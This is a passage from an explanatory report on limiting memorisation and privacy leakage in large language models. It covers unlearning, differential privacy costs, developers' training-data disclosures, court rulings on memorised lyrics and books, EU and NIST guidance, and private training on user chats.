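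He et al. tested MemFree on six pairs of models. It removed 75% of the extra copying in only one pair, and 37% of the claims in its biographies were then correct, compared with 53% for their own method. Instructing the model not to output copyrighted text had almost no effect. Neither MemFree nor the instruction changes the weights, so they offer no protection if somebody downloads the model.

Unlearning tries to remove specific text or knowledge from a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it to give that text a lower probability while training it on other text to preserve its abilities. This can take very little compute. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich used about one GPU-hour to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stop reciting *Harry Potter*. But the model often retains the knowledge. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models retained 21% of the knowledge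 that several unlearning methods were supposed to remove, and 83% when their weights were stored at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. Stout says unlearning can also damage the rest of the model. Hans and colleagues recommend it only for final touch-ups.

The table compares the methods. The costs are for training and data preparation, and leave out any slowdown when the model is in use.

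| Method | Guarantee | Added training cost | Large published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prediction | DP for a limited number of answers | many models, each on a small share of the data | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| PAC privacy | average success of attacks on the choice of training set | about 64 times ordinary fine-tuning, for text | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| Fisher information loss | precision of unbiased estimates about each record | calculating each record's effect on the model | linear and logistic regression |
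| Near access-freeness | probability of copying, for a single prompt | a second model, which can be small | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Deduplication | none | a search through the data | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters |
| Removing personal data | none | about 0.02% for a 70-billion-parameter model | Apertus 70B |
| Goldfish loss | none | 2% to 33% more text | Apertus 70B, 15 trillion tokens |
| Output filter | none | none | tests on Llama 3.1 70B |
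| Unlearning | none | as little as one GPU-hour | Llama 2 7B |

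## Why frontier developers rarely train this way

No developer appears to have announced a frontier model trained with differential privacy. The best evidence on current practice comes from the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data.

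The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark.

| Developer | User data in training | Data cleaning described |
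|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex interactions, unless the user opts out | deduplication, filtering to reduce personal information |
| Anthropic | chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it or sends feedback | filtering of illegal content |
| Google | data from Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps | deduplication, quality and safety filtering |
| Meta | interactions with the model, data from Facebook and Instagram | cleaning, filtering, summarisation and ratings |

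None of the four summaries mentions DP or any other proven limit on memorisation. The official template has no question about privacy techniques. It has an optional box for other information, which none of the four developers used.

The developers' longer safety documents add little. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one privacy measure, filtering to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 names deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. It runs to more than 300 pages, but its table of contents lists no section on memorised training data. The "contextual privacy" section of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* appears among tests of the model's behaviour, such as honesty and flattery, so it probably covers how the model handles personal information in conversation.

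Vague disclosures make this silence harder to interpret. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) gave most summaries a C for transparency and criticised phrases such as "may use". Meta mentions "privacy and safety safeguards" on its page about training data, a phrase that could cover many different measures.

Very likely, no released frontier model has a DP guarantee covering all its training data. A developer with such a guarantee would have good reason to advertise it, as Google did with VaultGemma, and private pretraining at frontier scale would probably take more compute than the largest known training run. A developer could have used DP for one small part of training, such as training on chats, without saying so.

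None of these documents explains why the developers don't use DP, but researchers have offered reasons. Ganesh and Charles, whose fine-tuning work is described earlier in this report, point to the compute that private pretraining needs, and privacy specialists point to the difficulty of defining a record in web text. Competition, cheaper privacy measures and weak legal pressure may also play a role, but this is inferred from the developers' situation.

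### People don't map onto web pages

Guaranteeing privacy for each person requires knowing which data belong to whom. Desfontaines, in *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, calls this "fundamentally impossible" for text crawled from the open web. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Hannah Brown, Katherine Lee and colleagues make the related argument that several people may know and repeat the same secret, and that whether repeating it is a breach depends on who is listening. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that its authors meant for the public.

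For example, a woman's illness might be mentioned on her own blog, on a charity's fundraising page and in a forum post about "my neighbour". To put everything about her in one record, the software would have to find all three pages and work out that she is the neighbour. The forum post may also reveal something about its author and her husband, so it belongs in their records too.

Even with software that linked pages to people perfectly, the developer would still have to limit how many training pages could mention each person. If the limit were 100, the training data could include no more than 100 pages that mention any one president, and a football report that names 22 players would count towards 22 limits. Exempting public figures would help, but the developer would have to decide who counts as one.

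A website is a much easier unit to identify, and treating each site as one record would protect people whose details appear on only one site. But a monthly snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covers only about 40 million registered domains. Under McKenna and colleagues' scaling law at ε = 4, even with 100 million records, more compute stops helping at less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest known training run. All of Wikipedia would also be a single record, so the model could learn almost nothing that only Wikipedia covers.

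Google avoided these problems in VaultGemma by protecting sequences instead of people or websites. No known unit of privacy for web text both protects people and leaves enough records to train a frontier model.

Desfontaines also argues that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy gets steeper as models grow. That fits what is known about training from scratch, but in fine-tuning, larger models can lose less accuracy. In the summarisation tests by He and colleagues, private fine-tuning reduced GPT-3's performance less than that of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Desfontaines would rather see developers train models of a reasonable size on data they fully understand. A company with one well-defined task could do this, but frontier developers sell general assistants that have to answer questions on almost any subject.

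### Competition and cheaper measures

A developer that trained its main model with differential privacy would get a weaker model, a much larger training bill, or both. VaultGemma scored about as well as a model from 2019. Nobody has measured the loss in performance at frontier scale, but even a much smaller loss could matter commercially. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 2025 and the Gemini 4 Argon card to October 2026, so a developer that fell a year behind would be selling the previous generation.

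The benefits of private training also go mostly to people who don't choose which model to use. A user quickly notices a wrong answer, but can't see that the model is less likely to reveal a stranger's address. If a law required every developer to use private training, none would be at a disadvantage to rivals in the same market, but all their models would still be weaker.

Less demanding measures remove much of the visible privacy problem. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes removing duplicates and excluding websites that mainly collect personal information. OpenAI's Privacy Filter model can also redact personal details from training text, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026).

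Desfontaines argues that such measures at best reduce the chance of problems in normal use and make attacks slightly harder. The extraction of nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports this, but it took hundreds of garbled prompts, which few ordinary users would try. A developer that worries mainly about complaints from ordinary users may therefore see little reason to accept the drawbacks of differentially private training to get a proof.

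Two American rulings from June 2025 suggest that reducing visible copying also helps in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use, and noted that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from reaching users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge noted that Meta's Llama models produced no more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books, even in response to prompts designed to extract text. Both rulings depended on other questions too, and neither binds other courts.

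### Whether the law requires a proof

No law found so far requires a developer to prove a numerical limit on what a model reveals. The EU requires developers to disclose training summaries, which they can do without changing how they train. California's privacy law gives people rights such as deletion and correction, but King, Klyman and colleagues report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting personal data. They also report that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they built with it, but has not yet done this to a large language model developer.

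European authorities have nevertheless begun to treat memorisation as legally important. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned, as researchers do in extraction tests, that the matches were too long and complex to be chance. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, that this was a form of copying, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining didn't cover it.

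The judgment was open to appeal, and other courts may disagree. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that an image model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the images it was trained on.

A guarantee like VaultGemma's would probably not have helped OpenAI in the Munich lyrics case. The lyrics of a hit song can appear on hundreds of websites. If they fill 100 training sequences, an ε of 2 per sequence becomes 200 for the song, which is too large to give a useful limit. OpenAI could have treated all copies of a song as one record, but that would require finding every copy, and it could then delete them instead. DP also would not address any copying done while collecting the training data.

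For personal data, the main guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board rejected the view that AI models trained on personal data are always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must both be insignificant:

- the probability that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
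- the probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment must cover every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists DP among the techniques that can support a claim of anonymity, but doesn't set a value of ε. It also expects regulators to look at how well the developer tested the model against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

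Passing this test would be valuable because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to the use of a truly anonymous model. A guarantee of ε = 2 for each person would be strong evidence, but whether it would be enough depends on how regulators interpret "insignificant" and whether they judge by the worst-case leakage or the much lower average.

A frontier developer would have a harder time passing, because for web text it could realistically protect only sequences, not people. If it used DP only for chats, the model could still reveal personal data from web text it was pretrained on without DP, so it probably wouldn't count as anonymous. The developer would also need a legal basis for collecting and training on personal data, however private the finished model was. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say explicitly that developers may rely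 on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data. That change would reduce the legal pressure on developers.

### What a claim of DP has to include

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on checking such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025). It is voluntary. NIST treats ε as only one part of a guarantee, and tells evaluators to consider other things as well:

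- the privacy unit, since a guarantee for single events may not protect a person who contributed many;
- whether the algorithm and the code really provide the stated guarantee, including against side channels;
- who can see the raw data, and how well the organisation protects it from theft or misuse.

Google disclosed VaultGemma's ε, δ, privacy unit, noise and sampling method, so outsiders can repeat the privacy calculation. The main weakness by NIST's criteria is that the privacy unit is a sequence rather than a person.

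NIST's parent agency, the US Department of Commerce, has since moved away from DP in official statistics. Desfontaines reports in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that in June 2026 the department banned adding noise to statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order doesn't cover AI training.

### Developers' use of chats

Chats are often more private than web pages, and each one comes from a known account. King and colleagues studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept them indefinitely. The chats may include health information and uploaded files. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats.

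In July 2025, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic as not training on chats unless the user opted in or the company flagged the conversation for breaking its rules. In September, Anthropic changed its policy so that it could use chats unless the user turned the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Existing users had to choose whether to allow training by 8 October to keep using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). If they allow it, Anthropic keeps the data for five years.

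The 2026 training summaries confirm that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still use this kind of data, though the rules on consent differ. The summaries don't show how much of it the developers use or at which stage of training.

### Where DP would fit

Private training on chats looks much more feasible than private pretraining. Suppose 100 million people allow a developer to train on their chats, and training takes 2,000 steps, each using one 1,000-token chat from each of 100,000 people. By the usual accounting, a noise multiplier of 0.8 would keep each person's ε below 4 at δ = 10^-9. The noise-batch ratio would be about seven times VaultGemma's, but the model would already have most of its skills from pretraining and would need only a fiftieth as many steps as VaultGemma's training.

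For a model with 450 billion active parameters, this would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or less than 1% of the compute guessed earlier for Claude Opus 4. This estimate leaves out the overhead of clipping gradients on a model split over many chips, which nobody has measured at this scale. Google's keyboard models show that privacy guarantees for people can work in a product, but those models are tiny.

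DP works well when a developer wants to use the chats to learn preferences that many people share, such as whether users like short answers or which explanations they rate highly, because no single user's data matters much. It works poorly for learning about rare failures, such as an error with an unusual file format that only one person reports. Engineers could still read the report and write their own training examples, but the guarantee wouldn't cover what those examples reveal about the report.

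A guarantee for each user also doesn't fully protect the people whom users discuss. If twenty colleagues ask a chatbot about the same manager's divorce, the divorce appears in twenty users' records. Hannah Brown and colleagues described this problem, though it should be rarer in chats than on the web.

Keeping chats for years also adds to the leakage, because each new model trained on them leaks more. Suppose a developer uses the same person's chats for four models a year over five years, each with ε = 4. Simple addition gives a total ε of 80 for the twenty models. If the evidence from each run follows a normal distribution, as in the simplest case described earlier, the total is about 22, which is still too high to put a meaningful limit on membership inference.

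The developer could avoid this by training a generator on the chats once, with differential privacy, and using its synthetic chats for all later models. All four developers in the table already train on synthetic data, so this would fit their existing methods.

Data from business customers are harder to train on with differential privacy because there are fewer businesses than users. If the privacy unit is a whole company and the developer has 10,000 corporate customers, a run of 200 steps at ε = 4 has a noise-batch ratio of at least 0.002, about 1,700 times VaultGemma's. Some developers avoid the problem by leaving such data out. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, neither OpenAI nor Google trained on data from its business services by default. A business can still privately fine-tune its own copy of a model, treating each of its customers as a record. It has the most reason to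 do so if people outside the business will use the model.
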